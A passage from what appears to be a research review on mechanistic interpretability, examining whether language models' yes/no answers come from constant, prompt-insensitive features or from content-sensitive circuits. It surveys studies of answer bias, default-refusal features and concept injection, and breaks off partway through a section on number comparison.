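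With equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" questions, ablating any one of the three features lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, so the drop in accuracy can't show whether a feature is constant or content-sensitive. D can show this, because the gap in D between "Yes" and "No" questions stays at 3 when either constant feature is ablated and falls to zero when the content-sensitive feature is ablated.

Llama 3.1 8B has a neuron in layer 23 that seems to work somewhat like the +3 feature. Its automatic label describes the word "is" in phrases about state capitals. Arora and colleagues scaled its activation to between zero and twice the normal value on 50 questions about state capitals. This changed the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", on most of the questions. The neuron apparently promotes capitals in general, so something else must determine which capital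 the model outputs.

Measuring influence on the "Yes" logit alone exaggerates the role of constant features further. Suppose the three features act only on the "Yes" logit, and add the imagined neuron that raises both logits by 5 because a yes/no answer is due. This neuron leaves D unchanged but has 43% of the absolute influence on the "Yes" logit (5 out of 11.5). The constant features' combined share rises to 87%, while the content-sensitive feature's share falls from 23% to 13%. The same problem affects any score that starts from a sum of logits. Arora and colleagues used the sum of the five highest logits for attribution in their capitals study, which also gives credit to features that raise all five equally.

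### Measuring insensitivity to the prompt

The most direct measure is the variance of a feature's contribution over a set of prompts x,

V_i = Var_x[c_i(x)].

In the example, the constant features have a variance of zero, and the content-sensitive feature has a variance of 2.25 if half of the correct answers are "Yes". The pattern hypothesis predicts features with a large average contribution and a standard deviation that is small by comparison. Low variance alone is not enough, since a feature that always contributes little also has low variance.

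One can also ask how much of the variation in D each feature accounts for:

R_i = Cov(c_i, D) / Var(D).

If the contributions sum to D, the values of R_i sum to 1, though a single value can be negative if the feature tends to push against the answer. In the example, the shares of influence are 46%, 31% and 23%, while the shares of variation are 0%, 0% and 100%. Weighting the mean layer by R_i instead of s_i raises it from 8.3 to 20. The model therefore answers mostly through early features when measured by influence, but entirely through a late feature when measured by variation.

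Another common approach compares the sets of features that are active on two prompts. If these sets are A and B, their overlap (the Jaccard index) is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

so two sets of 40 features that have 30 in common overlap by 30/50, or 0.6. This measure ignores what the features do. In the example, the same three features are active on every prompt, so J is 1 even between two prompts with opposite answers. Weighting each feature by its absolute contribution would not help, because +1.5 and −1.5 have the same size.

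The overlap also depends on the type of feature. A transcoder feature's activation is never negative, so its direct contribution cannot change sign while the output direction and w are fixed. A transcoder would therefore need one feature for the +1.5 and another for the −1.5. Two prompts with opposite answers would then share two of four features, and J would be 0.5. A neuron in a gated MLP can have a positive or negative activation, so a single neuron could supply both values. Arora and colleagues describe a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

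It is also unclear how much overlap to expect by chance. Two random sets of 40 features from a dictionary of 16,000 would share 0.1 features on average, so almost any real overlap looks large by comparison. But two yes/no prompts usually share most of their tokens, and features that detect "Answer" or a question mark will fire on both. A fairer comparison would be with prompts that use the same template but ask for a name or a number.

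### Constant features and features that follow a concept

A feature can be stable across prompts because it contributes the same amount whatever the input, or because it responds only to the property in question and not to the wording, as concept-based answering requires.

Distinguishing them takes prompts that vary both the question and the wording. Suppose one asks whether a whale is a fish and whether a trout is a fish, and phrases each question as "Is a ... a fish?" and as "Do ... belong to the fishes?". Three imaginary features might contribute as follows:

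| Feature | Whale, "Is" | Whale, "Do" | Trout, "Is" | Trout, "Do" | Variance between questions | Variance between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the concept | −1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Follows the wording | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The last two columns come from a standard way of splitting a variance. If q is the question and w the wording, then

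Var(c) = Var_q(E_w[c]) + E_q(Var_w[c]).

The first term measures how much the average contribution varies between questions, and the second measures how much the contribution varies between wordings of the same question. If we reworded only the whale question, neither of the first two features would show any variance.

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tests Gemma-2-27B on puzzles such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa,", where the correct continuation is "Ottawa". The model has to work out from the examples that it should name the capital of each city's country, though the prompt never mentions a country. Other versions ask for the country's calling code instead of its capital, or start from universities or landmarks.

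The researchers looked for heads sensitive to the type of output by patching between prompts that differ only in whether the answers are capitals or calling codes. Most of the heads they then examined are in the deeper layers. These heads' outputs were very similar (in cosine similarity) whenever two prompts called for the same type of answer, even in control prompts where the researchers had shuffled the answers, so that "Sydney" might come before "Paris". The heads therefore seem to represent "a capital comes next", regardless of which city the prompt names or whether the examples make sense.

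Someone who had only used prompts about capitals would probably have classed these heads as constant. Adding the calling-code prompts shows that the heads follow a concept, the type of answer. A feature for "a yes/no answer is due" could well behave the same way. It would have almost no variance over yes/no prompts but would switch off when the prompt asks for a name. Whether a feature counts as insensitive to the prompt therefore depends on the set of prompts.

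A head that follows a concept may also fail to determine the answer, because it may follow the wrong concept. The heads for "capital" can't distinguish Ottawa from Paris. For that, Gemma-2-27B relies heavily on a pair of heads in layer 24 that represent the country. Their outputs stay similar when the country is the same, even if one prompt has a city and asks for the capital while the other has a university and asks for the calling code. Patching shows that the model uses this information. When the pair's output from a university and calling-code prompt was copied into a city and capital prompt, the capital of the university's country became the top answer more than 40% of the time and was in the top ten at least 73% of the time. Before patching, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands.

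A representation can be stable without having much influence on the answer. With only two examples in the prompt, the outputs of the layer-24 heads already differed somewhat by country, but patching them had little effect. The effect became strong as the number of examples rose to 20. Cosine similarity alone would not have shown this change in effect, so it is weak evidence about what drives an answer.

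### What stays the same from prompt to prompt

The pattern hypothesis places the constant features mostly in early or middle layers. A result in Birardi's *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) seems to fit. He selected 39 influential features from Gemma-2-2B's attribution graph for the Dallas question and checked which behaved the same way when the prompt was about Oakland and the answer was "Sacramento". He counted a feature as transferring if its activation overlap was above 0.8, and 25 of the 39 (64%) met that criterion. In this 26-layer model, the mean layer of the features that transferred was 6.3, against 16.4 for the other 14.

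The transfer of features between the two prompts is less informative than it looks, because the transferred features mainly respond to words and relations that both prompts contain, such as "capital", "state" and "containing". Early features often detect individual tokens, so they fire again when those tokens reappear. The features that failed to transfer mostly promote specific answers such as "Austin" or "Texas", which the second prompt does not call for. A feature for the word "capital" that fires on both prompts is still sensitive to the prompt, because it would presumably stop firing if the prompt asked about rivers.

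Some late features also transfer. One in layer 20 of the same model fires in many contexts on words like "is" and "the" just before a capital is due. It seems similar to the heads for "capital" in Gemma-2-27B. Birardi presents the whole comparison as descriptive because it uses a single pair of prompts and no interventions.

His criterion also measures activation, which may be only weakly related to influence. In his data, the correlation between a feature's activation strength and its influence was 0.02. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) found a similar gap with a different method. It generates attribution graphs for prompts altered with a perturbing token and sorts the nodes by how much their activation varies. It calls the quarter that vary least "core" nodes, which it associates with stable reasoning, and the quarter that vary most "variant" nodes.

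| Nodes | Average change in activation | Average change in influence |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 41% | 40% |
| Random | 122% | 45% |
| Variant | 202% | 49% |

The nodes were sorted by activation, so the large differences in activation are unsurprising. Influence is the more interesting test, and it changed almost as much in the core nodes as in the variant ones. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, it changed more in the core nodes. A stable activation is therefore poor evidence of a stable contribution. A quarter of the nodes in any model are "core" by definition, so the existence of core nodes does not support the pattern hypothesis.

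A model may also use the same components on different prompts but pass different information between them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging over many. The method starts from a head that attends from one token to another. It splits what earlier components wrote into "signals", each of which is one component's output along one direction that the head reads. It then removes the most important signals until the head's attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become the edges of the circuit, and the method then repeats this for the heads further upstream.

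They applied it to sentences like "When Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom gave a ring to", which the model should complete with "Anna". The circuits for this one task fell into clusters. In GPT-2, the clusters depended mainly on the order of the names, so the model used a different circuit if Tom came first. In Pythia-160M, they depended on small changes in wording. Across four languages, the models reused many of the same components, but the signals between them were often specific to one language.

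Measuring overlap between languages by comparing lists of heads would suggest that the model does the same thing in each language, while comparing signals would suggest that it often does not. Averaging over prompts can also hide differences. If one feature contributes +2 for one order of the names and nothing for the other, and a second feature does the reverse, each contributes +1 on average. These averages describe a circuit in which both features contribute equally, but the model doesn't use that circuit on any prompt.

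Franco and colleagues' results are evidence against a single fixed circuit even within a narrow task. They don't support concept-based answering either, since a model insensitive to wording would not need a different circuit when the names switch places. However, the task only involves copying a name from earlier in the prompt, and two of the three models in the study are very small by current standards.

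### Constant features in published circuits

Researchers often remove features that are active on nearly every input. Arora and colleagues noticed 12 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that appeared in their circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. They excluded these neurons by hand because always-active neurons did not seem to provide useful information about the task. Eight of the 12 are in the first half of the model's 32 layers, and the rest are between layers 16 and 23.

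This is probably the closest finding in the circuits literature to the features that the pattern hypothesis describes, but it leaves the main question open. The paper doesn't report how much attribution the 12 neurons had. The datasets covered capitals, addition, antonyms and guesses about the user, but all used a similar template in which the model's reply starts with "Answer:", so the neurons might be reacting to that template. Because the scores came from a sum of logits, the neurons may also raise the logits of all the likely answers together without affecting the choice between two of them.

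Whether constant neurons show up in a circuit depends on the baseline used to score them. Arora and colleagues use two versions of their score. The paired version, like attribution patching, multiplies a gradient by the change in a neuron's activation between two prompts with opposite answers, so a constant neuron always scores zero. The unpaired version multiplies the gradient by the activation itself and can give the same neuron a large score.

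The method for testing circuits also misses constant neurons. One of the benchmarks resembles a yes/no decision because the model must choose between two verb forms, such as "is" after "The parent" and "are" after "The parents". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's logit difference almost perfectly. But the researchers held all other neurons at their average values during this test, so constant neurons outside the circuit kept contributing as usual. The figure of 200 therefore estimates how many neurons carry the difference between singular and plural, and there could be any number of influential constant neurons besides.

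Labelling can also remove constant features. Ameisen and colleagues left "boring" features out of their hand-drawn diagrams, and Patel and colleagues made this practice an explicit rule. They use a language model, GPT-5 mini, to sort the features of an attribution graph into named groups. They tell the model not to create groups for the format of the prompt, such as "fact prompt" or "fill-in-the-blank", because these describe "the wrapper, not the reasoning content". Such features go into "Ungrouped", along with most grammatical ones.

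The rule suits the method's purpose of finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. On 100 questions about capitals, the method found a group for the unnamed state or country 97 times. But the rule also means that the labelled graphs can't show how much of an answer comes from the form of the prompt. Across 15 graphs, the method grouped an average of about 208 features. Graphs at that level of pruning have around 585 features, so well over half stayed ungrouped. Some of those were noise or irrelevant to the prompt, and the paper does not report how much influence the format features had.

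To test the pattern hypothesis, one would have to keep the ungrouped features and always-active neurons that these papers leave out. One would then measure their contributions to D on a large set of yes/no questions and compare the size of the contributions with their variance.

### How the choice of units changes the result

All of these measures depend on what counts as one feature. Suppose one feature has 40% of the influence and twelve others have 5% each. A second dictionary for the same model splits the large feature into ten features that fire together, with 4% each:

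| Measure | One feature with 40% | Ten features with 4% each |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share | 40% | 5% |
| Share of the top 10 | 85% | 50% |
| Features needed for 80% | 9 | 17 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.32 | 0.05 |

One feature dominates the answer in the first dictionary and none does in the second, even though the model's computation is the same. Grouping features into supernodes has the reverse effect, since it can combine ten features with 4% each into one group with 40%.

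The choice of units also affects how much influence constant features appear to have. The constants +3 and −2 account for 77% of the absolute influence when they count as two features. If a dictionary combined them into a single feature, that feature would contribute +1 and its share of the absolute influence would be 1/2.5, or 40%, even though all the answers would stay the same.

Splitting can also make a constant contribution look variable. A dictionary might replace one feature that always contributes +3 with ten features, one per topic, each contributing +3 on its own topic and nothing on the others. If the topics are equally common, each feature's contribution has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 3² = 0.81, even though the ten contributions add up to +3 on every prompt. Avoiding this mistake requires adding up the contributions of related features before computing the variance.

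Circuit size depends heavily on which units are measured. On the verb task, Arora and colleagues found circuits about 100 times smaller when they measured MLP neurons before the layer's output matrix instead of after it. So it can be accurate to say that a few hundred units produce a behaviour and also that tens of thousands do, even for the same model and task.

The choice of unit also affects where in the model the influence seems to be. Before the output matrix, the most influential neurons were spread fairly evenly over the layers. After it, they were heavily concentrated in the last two layers, and the influential dimensions of the residual stream also leaned towards later layers. An influence-weighted mean layer would therefore depend on the unit, and the claim that early or middle layers dominate is hard to test without first choosing one.

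Feature splitting may be less of a problem than the imaginary dictionaries suggest, at least for some tasks. On the verb task, Arora and colleagues also compared dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 features for Gemma-2-2B and found no significant difference in circuit size. If the larger dictionary had split the important features into many parts, it should have needed much larger circuits. It is unclear whether this would hold for yes/no questions, where the relevant features may be about whales or planets and a larger dictionary has more room for specific topics.

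The number of components also depends on the tracing method, even with the same units. On the two-name task, an older version of Franco and colleagues' method found an average of 688 components per prompt in Gemma-2 2B. The new version found 87, because it removed components that were unnecessary for the attention patterns being explained.

The signed contribution of a whole MLP layer to D doesn't depend on how one divides the layer into features, as long as one includes the dictionary's reconstruction error. The average of D over a balanced set of questions can be computed without features. In the example with the constants +3 and −2, this average is +1, the total of the constant features in each of these decompositions.

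## Leanings towards yes or no that do not depend on the question

The average of D over a balanced set of questions (half with the correct answer "Yes") gives a rough estimate of a model's answer bias, so most evidence on these biases comes from models' behaviour. Fewer studies have looked for the components that cause them, and those have found both fixed preferences and default answers that the right content can switch off.

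### Yes/no bias in 16 open models

Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, tested 16 open-weight models on two balanced sets of yes/no questions that they built from existing minimal pairs. For the first set, they turned statements about properties into questions such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?" and "Does a trolley bask in the sun?", and sampled 2,100 of them. Each of the 2,056 questions in the second set follows a sentence of context. For example, the answer to "Is Chao helping Yan?" is "Yes" after "Chao is making Yan's job easier", but "No" if the context has "harder" instead.

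The models came from four families (Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo), each with base and instruction-tuned versions. Bhatt and Ivanova took whichever of "Yes" and "No" had the higher probability as the answer, and defined the bias as

bias = (number of "Yes" answers − number of "No" answers) / number of questions.

A model that answers "Yes" to 30% of the questions has a bias of −0.4. On a balanced set, it gets at least 20% of the questions wrong, because it answers "No" to 70% of them and "No" is correct for only 50%.

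For a given question set and prompt format, all models in a family leaned the same way, but the direction often changed between sets and formats. When the prompt contained only the question, all four families leaned towards "Yes" on the property questions. Three of them (MPT, Qwen and OLMo) leaned towards "No" on the questions with context. Adding an instruction and two worked examples reduced the bias in every family except MPT, whose slight leaning towards "Yes" on the property questions became a leaning towards "No". Instruction-tuned models were less biased than their base versions, by 0.04 to 0.17 on average.

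A single feature that adds the same amount to D on every yes/no prompt can't explain why the same models lean in opposite directions on two sets of questions. Several features that respond to the topic or format could explain it. The leaning could also come from the content-sensitive features, since their contributions need not average to zero on a balanced set. For example, a model that answers "Yes" only when it detects positive evidence would lean towards "No" on questions that are hard for it.

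### Correcting for the leaning

To correct for a leaning, one estimates it on some questions and subtracts it from D on others:

1. Compute D for n questions, half of which have the correct answer "Yes".
2. Take the average, b = (1/n) Σ D_i.
3. For each new question, compute D − b and answer "Yes" if the result is positive.
4. Compare the accuracy with that of the original answers.

In the earlier example with an answer bias of +4.0, D is +0.5 for the whale, which gives a wrong "Yes", and +6.0 for the trout. Subtracting their average, 3.25, gives −2.75 and +2.75, so both answers are now correct. In practice, the average would come from other questions. This estimate is lower than the true bias of 4.0 because the content contributions (−3.5 and +2.0) average −0.75, and the procedure removes that average along with the bias.

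Bhatt and Ivanova estimated the leaning on 80% of each question set and used it to correct the other 20%, repeating this with different splits until they had corrected every question. Their formula shifts the two log-probabilities in opposite directions by half the estimated leaning, which changes the difference between them by the full amount. The paper describes adding the full amount to the "Yes" score, but this is presumably a slip, because it would double the leaning. They also tried a simpler correction that estimates the leaning from an empty prompt containing only the token that marks the start of a text.

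| Questions | Prompt | Empty-prompt correction: change in bias | Change in accuracy | Correction from similar questions: change in bias | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties | Question only | −151% | −13% | −102% | +1% |
| Properties | With examples | −56% | +2% | −93% | +7% |
| With context | Question only | −136% | −6% | −91% | +2% |
| With context | With examples | −208% | −1% | −106% | +5% |

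Changes are relative to the uncorrected averages. A change of −100% in the bias removes it, and −200% replaces it with an equally large bias in the other direction. The correction from similar questions removed nearly all of the bias. The empty-prompt correction often overcorrected, so the bias in these answers isn't simply a general preference for one of the two words.

Accuracy improved much less than bias did. Subtracting a constant only moves the threshold between "Yes" and "No", so it turns some wrong answers into right ones and some right answers into wrong ones. If D were unrelated to the correct answer, accuracy would stay at about 50% wherever the threshold was. The gains of 5% and 7% therefore suggest that D depended on the question and that the leaning had hidden part of this dependence.

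### Leaning towards a word, a position or a verdict

A model that answers "No" too often after the instruction "Answer yes or no" may be biased towards the word "no", towards the option printed last, or towards rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these biases by changing one factor at a time. The study ran 1.35 million trials on 20 moral dilemmas, using 10 models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families with different reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations.

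Each dilemma ends with either "Do you APPROVE" or "Do you OPPOSE" a course of action. Let Y_a and Y_o be the probabilities of answering "yes" to the two versions. Then

stance = Y_a − Y_o and leaning = Y_a + Y_o − 1.

A model that answers "yes" to "approve" 80% of the time and to "oppose" 20% of the time has a stance of +0.6 and no leaning. If it answers "yes" 30% and 10% of the time instead, its stance is +0.2 and its leaning is −0.6, towards "no".

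Huang then reversed the order of the options. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a leaning of −0.91 when "yes" came first and −0.49 when "no" came first (the second figure is calculated from the published components). The average, −0.70, is the pull towards the word "no". Half the difference, −0.21, is the pull towards whichever option came last.

A third version isolates the verdict by replacing the words "yes" and "no" with letters, such as "A" and "B", and varying which letter means which. A model that prefers the affirmative verdict would pick the letter that means "yes" whether the question uses "approve" or "oppose".

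| Model, without reasoning | Leaning with "yes" printed first | Word | Position | Verdict (letter version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | about −0.05 | +0.42 |

The two Claude models leaned towards a particular word and a particular position among the options, but showed no clear preference for rejecting the proposed action. Every sizeable position effect in the Claude models favoured the last option, while both Gemini models favoured the first.

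GPT-5.6-Luna looks unbiased in the yes/no version but has the largest verdict effect of any model. Huang argues that tests with yes/no words miss this preference for the affirmative verdict. However, the word effect in those tests should already include it, since "yes" is affirmative in both versions of the question. Either a preference for the word "no" cancels it, or it appears mainly when the model answers with letters. The verdict effect also depends on how the question is flipped. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping one verb, the effect fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, and the confidence intervals included zero.

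All 23 configurations had at least one effect whose 95% interval excluded zero. The intervals are not adjusted for the number of comparisons, so some of the small effects could be due to chance, but an effect of −0.70 almost certainly isn't. Reasoning before answering reduced the largest leanings. For Sonnet 4.5, it moved the total towards zero by 0.70.

### A constant leaning matters most when the content is balanced

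Huang's leanings were large on dilemmas where a model had no clear preference and almost absent where it did. This is what one would expect if a constant is added to a contribution from the content. Huang fits a model of this kind, which in terms of D amounts to

D = (θ + m)/s for "approve" and D = (−θ + m)/s for "oppose".

Here θ is the model's stance on the dilemma, which Huang estimated separately by asking for ratings on a numerical scale. The leaning towards yes or no is m, and s is how sharply the answer changes with the stance.

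If m = 0.4 and s = 0.2, the leaning adds +2 to D on every prompt. When the stance is zero, D is +2 for both questions, and the model answers "yes" to each 88% of the time. When the stance is +1, D is +7 for "approve" and −3 for "oppose", so the model answers "yes" 99.9% of the time for "approve" and 5% for "oppose". The measured leaning falls from 0.76 to 0.05, although the leaning still adds +2 to D.

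A small leaning on a set of questions is therefore weak evidence that a model has no constant bias. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning probably has little constant bias, because it showed almost no word effect even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis were close calls for it. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small average leaning, but only three dilemmas were close calls for it, and according to the fit, the small average comes from two larger biases in opposite directions. These fits use sampled answers from models whose internals Huang could not inspect, so they don't show that a single feature produces the constant bias.

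Even when the question format heavily biased the answers, cancelling out the bias recovered the models' stance on each dilemma. Huang asked the models to state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify the responses. These decisions agreed closely with the numerical ratings (a median correlation of 0.87 across configurations), as did the stance computed from the flipped yes/no questions. Because the dilemmas have no agreed correct answers, this agreement is evidence of consistency rather than knowledge.

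### Attention heads that favour "No"

In an earlier study, *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of such a leaning in attention heads. They found that several models answered "No" too often on yes/no questions that require mathematical or logical reasoning. The models were usually right when they answered "Yes", but they answered "No" to many questions where "Yes" was correct.

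Their prompts included the instruction "you MUST answer Yes or No". For each head, they compared how much attention later tokens paid to each of the two answer words:

score = Σ (A_Yes + A_No) · ln(A_No / A_Yes),

where A is an attention weight and the sum runs over the positions after the instruction. A position that gives "No" a weight of 0.3 and "Yes" a weight of 0.1 adds 0.4 × ln 3, or about 0.44. The score is high for heads that attend strongly to the answer words and favour "No".

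Yu and colleagues ranked the heads separately on three types of reasoning questions. In each of four open models, 74% to 80% of the top 100 heads were the same across types. One of the models, Llama 3 8B, has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 100 would share only about ten. The sum of the scores over all heads correlated with the model's confidence in "No", with coefficients between 0.36 and 0.63. The follow-up *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) links the way different prompting methods affect the bias to changes in the same attention pattern.

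The overlap is good evidence that these heads attend to "No" largely regardless of the question. It is weaker evidence that they cause the answer, because a head can attend to a word without writing anything that raises that word's logit. "No" also comes after "Yes" in the instruction, so some of these heads may favour whichever option comes last rather than "No" itself. Telling these apart would require reversing the order of the options, as Huang did.

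Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned the highest-scoring heads on questions that the models had wrongly answered "No". This narrowed the gap between the two kinds of error while roughly preserving or improving accuracy. But the correct answer to every training question was "Yes", so training other heads on the same questions might also have reduced the leaning.

### GPT-2's preference for option A

Li and Gao (2025), in *Anchored Answers*, traced a much stronger bias to individual components. They gave multiple-choice questions to OpenAI's four GPT-2 models from 2019, using only test questions where the correct answer was not "A". GPT-2 Large still chose "A" on 98% to 100% of the questions, depending on the dataset. The range was 82% to 97% for GPT-2 Medium, 17% to 98% for the largest model, GPT-2 XL, and 32% to 63% for GPT-2 Small. The preference persisted when they replaced the questions with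 random characters or words, especially in the two largest models, which is direct evidence that it does not depend on what the question says.

To find the cause, they computed how much more each component at the final position adds to the logit of "A" than to that of the correct letter. The MLP layers with the largest effect were all late: layer 9 of 12 in GPT-2 Small, 20 of 24 in Medium, 34 of 36 in Large, and 37, 38 and 44 of 48 in XL (counting from zero). The final one or two layers had the opposite effect, but it was too weak to change the answer. This effect may reflect some information about the correct option, or only a general tendency against "A", which was never correct.

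Within these layers, Li and Gao found single neurons whose output vectors favour "A". In GPT-2 Large, for example, one neuron in layer 34 met their criteria on all five datasets. The tokens these vectors promote most include "The", "This", "A" and "There" in GPT-2 Small, and "a", "an" and "another" in GPT-2 Medium. The vocabulary has the same entry for "A" as an option letter and as an article at the start of a sentence. So the neurons may be promoting common ways of beginning a sentence, which leads to wrong answers in the multiple-choice format.

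Li and Gao then edited the output vector v of a chosen neuron:

v_new = v − u_A + 8 u_correct,

where u_A and u_correct are the unembedding vectors of "A" and of the letter B, C, D or E. Editing one neuron in GPT-2 Small raised accuracy on the selected questions from zero to 100% on every dataset. The best edits to Large and XL reached at least 90%, while the edit to Medium had mixed results, from 27% to 99%.

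The experiment shows that one late neuron can determine which letter the model outputs, but these accuracies don't show that the models already encoded the correct answers. The edit subtracts the direction for "A" once and adds the direction of another letter eight times, so most of the change comes from promoting that letter. A score of 100% on school science questions is also implausible for a model with 124 million parameters if the edit only removed a bias. Subtracting the "A" direction without adding anything would have been a better test of how much the neuron contributes to the bias.

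Changing the attention heads was much less effective. Swapping a head's attention weights between "A" and the correct letter fixed over 90% of the answers on one dataset in GPT-2 Medium, but usually changed few answers elsewhere. The MLP edits slightly worsened general performance, raising GPT-2 Small's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 31.2 to 33.5 on a set of Wikipedia articles.

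### Default answers that content can override

A default favours one answer, as a fixed leaning does, but other features can switch it off. Suppose that two models give the same D on every question, and that each has one feature that promotes "No":

| | Fixed leaning, "Yes" correct | Fixed leaning, "No" correct | Default, "Yes" correct | Default, "No" correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The "No" feature | −1 | −1 | 0 | −4 |
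| All other features | +3 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| D | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| D without the "No" feature | +3 | −1 | +2 | +2 |

Removing the "No" feature from the first model changes no answers. Removing it from the second model changes every answer to "Yes", because it is the only feature whose direct contribution differs between the questions. Its activation depends on how earlier parts of the model process the question's content. In a test that used only questions whose correct answer is "No", its constant contribution of −4 would look like a fixed bias.

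Lindsey and colleagues found a default of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, though not on yes/no questions. They asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name that is invented or at least obscure, and the model generated an apology stating that it could find no record of him. Features that are active on almost any chat prompt activated a group of "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names activated the group further. When the question named Michael Jordan instead, features for known entities and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball".

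Interventions mostly supported this account. Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question wasn't enough to cause a refusal, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

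The default can also be overridden for the wrong reason. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Several known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The override therefore depends on the content of the question, but in this case the cause seems to have been a familiar name rather than knowledge of the fact.

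### A default "No" to a question about injected concepts

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* examines a model's default answer to a yes-or-no question. The researchers added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Without an injection, the model never claimed to detect one. With an injection at layer 37 of 62, it claimed to detect one in about 39% of trials, averaged over 500 concepts.

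To find out why, they computed each transcoder feature's direct contribution to D at the last token of the prompt. They took the 200 features that pushed most strongly towards "No" and called them "gates". Many of these respond to text in or just before negative answers. They tend to be most active when there is no injection, and a strong injection along a concept's direction or its opposite suppresses them.

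Two interventions test whether this matters for the answer:

| Intervention on the gates | Rate of claimed detection before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injection present, gates returned to their activations without one | 39.5% | 10.1% |
| No injection, gates set to their activations with one | 0% | up to 25.1% |

So "No" is the default, and a "Yes" depends in large part on suppressing the gates. The 200 features that pushed most strongly towards "Yes" had no comparable effect. Returning them to their usual activations hardly changed the detection rate, and copying their activations into runs without an injection produced almost no detections. A ranking by direct contributions would have listed both the gates and these features as important.

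The features that suppress the gates are spread much more widely. The researchers identified hundreds of thousands of these "evidence carriers", which are most common in layer 38, just after the injection. Some respond to particular concepts and others to general properties of text, such as interjections. Ablating all of them roughly doubled the activation of the strongest gate, but ablating the top-ranked ones had only a modest effect on detection. No single attention head seemed to matter. Averaging out the MLP in layer 45, which contains the strongest gate, lowered detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any layer.

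The default seems to come from training after pre-training. The base model reported an injection in 42% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. The strongest gate also responded much less clearly to injections in the base model. In another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, false reports fell to nearly zero only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

One objection is that any strong disturbance may push a model towards "Yes" on questions it would normally answer "No". Godet, whom the paper cites, injected concepts into Mistral 22B and found a similar shift in the logits for control questions such as "Do you believe that 1+1=3?". The researchers reply that no single "Yes" direction can explain their results. Among pairs of concepts that the model detects well, the difference between the two vectors triggered detection in both directions 23% of the time, whereas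 a single linear "Yes" direction would allow detection in only one of them.

This reply rules out the simplest version of the objection, but many kinds of disturbance might still switch off general-purpose "No" features, which would fit the description of the gates fairly well. Godet also found that a model could locate injections at above-chance rates in a task without yes/no answers, so a general push towards "Yes" is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But concept injection is highly artificial, and the circuit for an ordinary factual question could be quite different.

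### What this means for the pattern hypothesis

GPT-2's preference for "A" on random text shows that a few components can determine an answer regardless of the question. A model with such a strong preference is answering from a fixed pattern. The heads that attend to "No" may have a similar but weaker effect in larger models.

The GPT-2 neurons are in late layers, and so are the Gemma gates, between layers 45 and 61. This doesn't fit the claim that these components are mostly in early or middle layers. However, both studies selected components by their direct effect on the logits, which favours late ones. Earlier features could still activate them, as the features for chat prompts do in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

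A constant leaning also can't fully explain models whose answers depend on the question. The gains Bhatt and Ivanova report, and the stable stances in Huang's flipped questions, indicate that the content affects the answer in addition to the leaning.

That contribution might not come from the relevant concept. Bhatt and Ivanova chose property questions with randomly sampled wrong subjects, such as the trolley basking in the sun, so a model could answer many of them by word association. The Karpathy case has a similar problem, because a familiar name can override the default even when the model lacks the answer. Correcting for an answer bias makes it easier to see how D responds to the question, but we have to trace the features that carry the content to find out what drives that response.

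## Circuits that work out the answer from the content of the question

If a model's answers depend on the question, something in the model must make D differ between questions with different answers. Researchers have traced circuits that do this for a few kinds of two-way answer. In these circuits, attention heads read information from certain tokens, other components compare or combine it, and a final set of components changes the logits. Researchers found most of these circuits by patching between prompts with opposite answers, which does not show how large the constant contributions to D are.

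### Comparing two numbers

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a student workshop paper, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked six open models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". All six gave the correct answer a higher logit than the wrong one on at least 98% of 1,000 random prompts. The researchers paired each true comparison with a false one by swapping the two numbers, then copied internal values from the model's run on the true prompt into its run on the false one. They scored each component by how much copying its values closed the gap in logits between the two runs, from 0 for no change to 1 for the same result as on the true prompt.

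In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, the information takes the following route:

1. The tokenizer splits each number into digits. Patching the vector at the first digit of either number changes the logits.
2. Head 12 in layer 20 passes information to heads 5 and 7 in layer 24.
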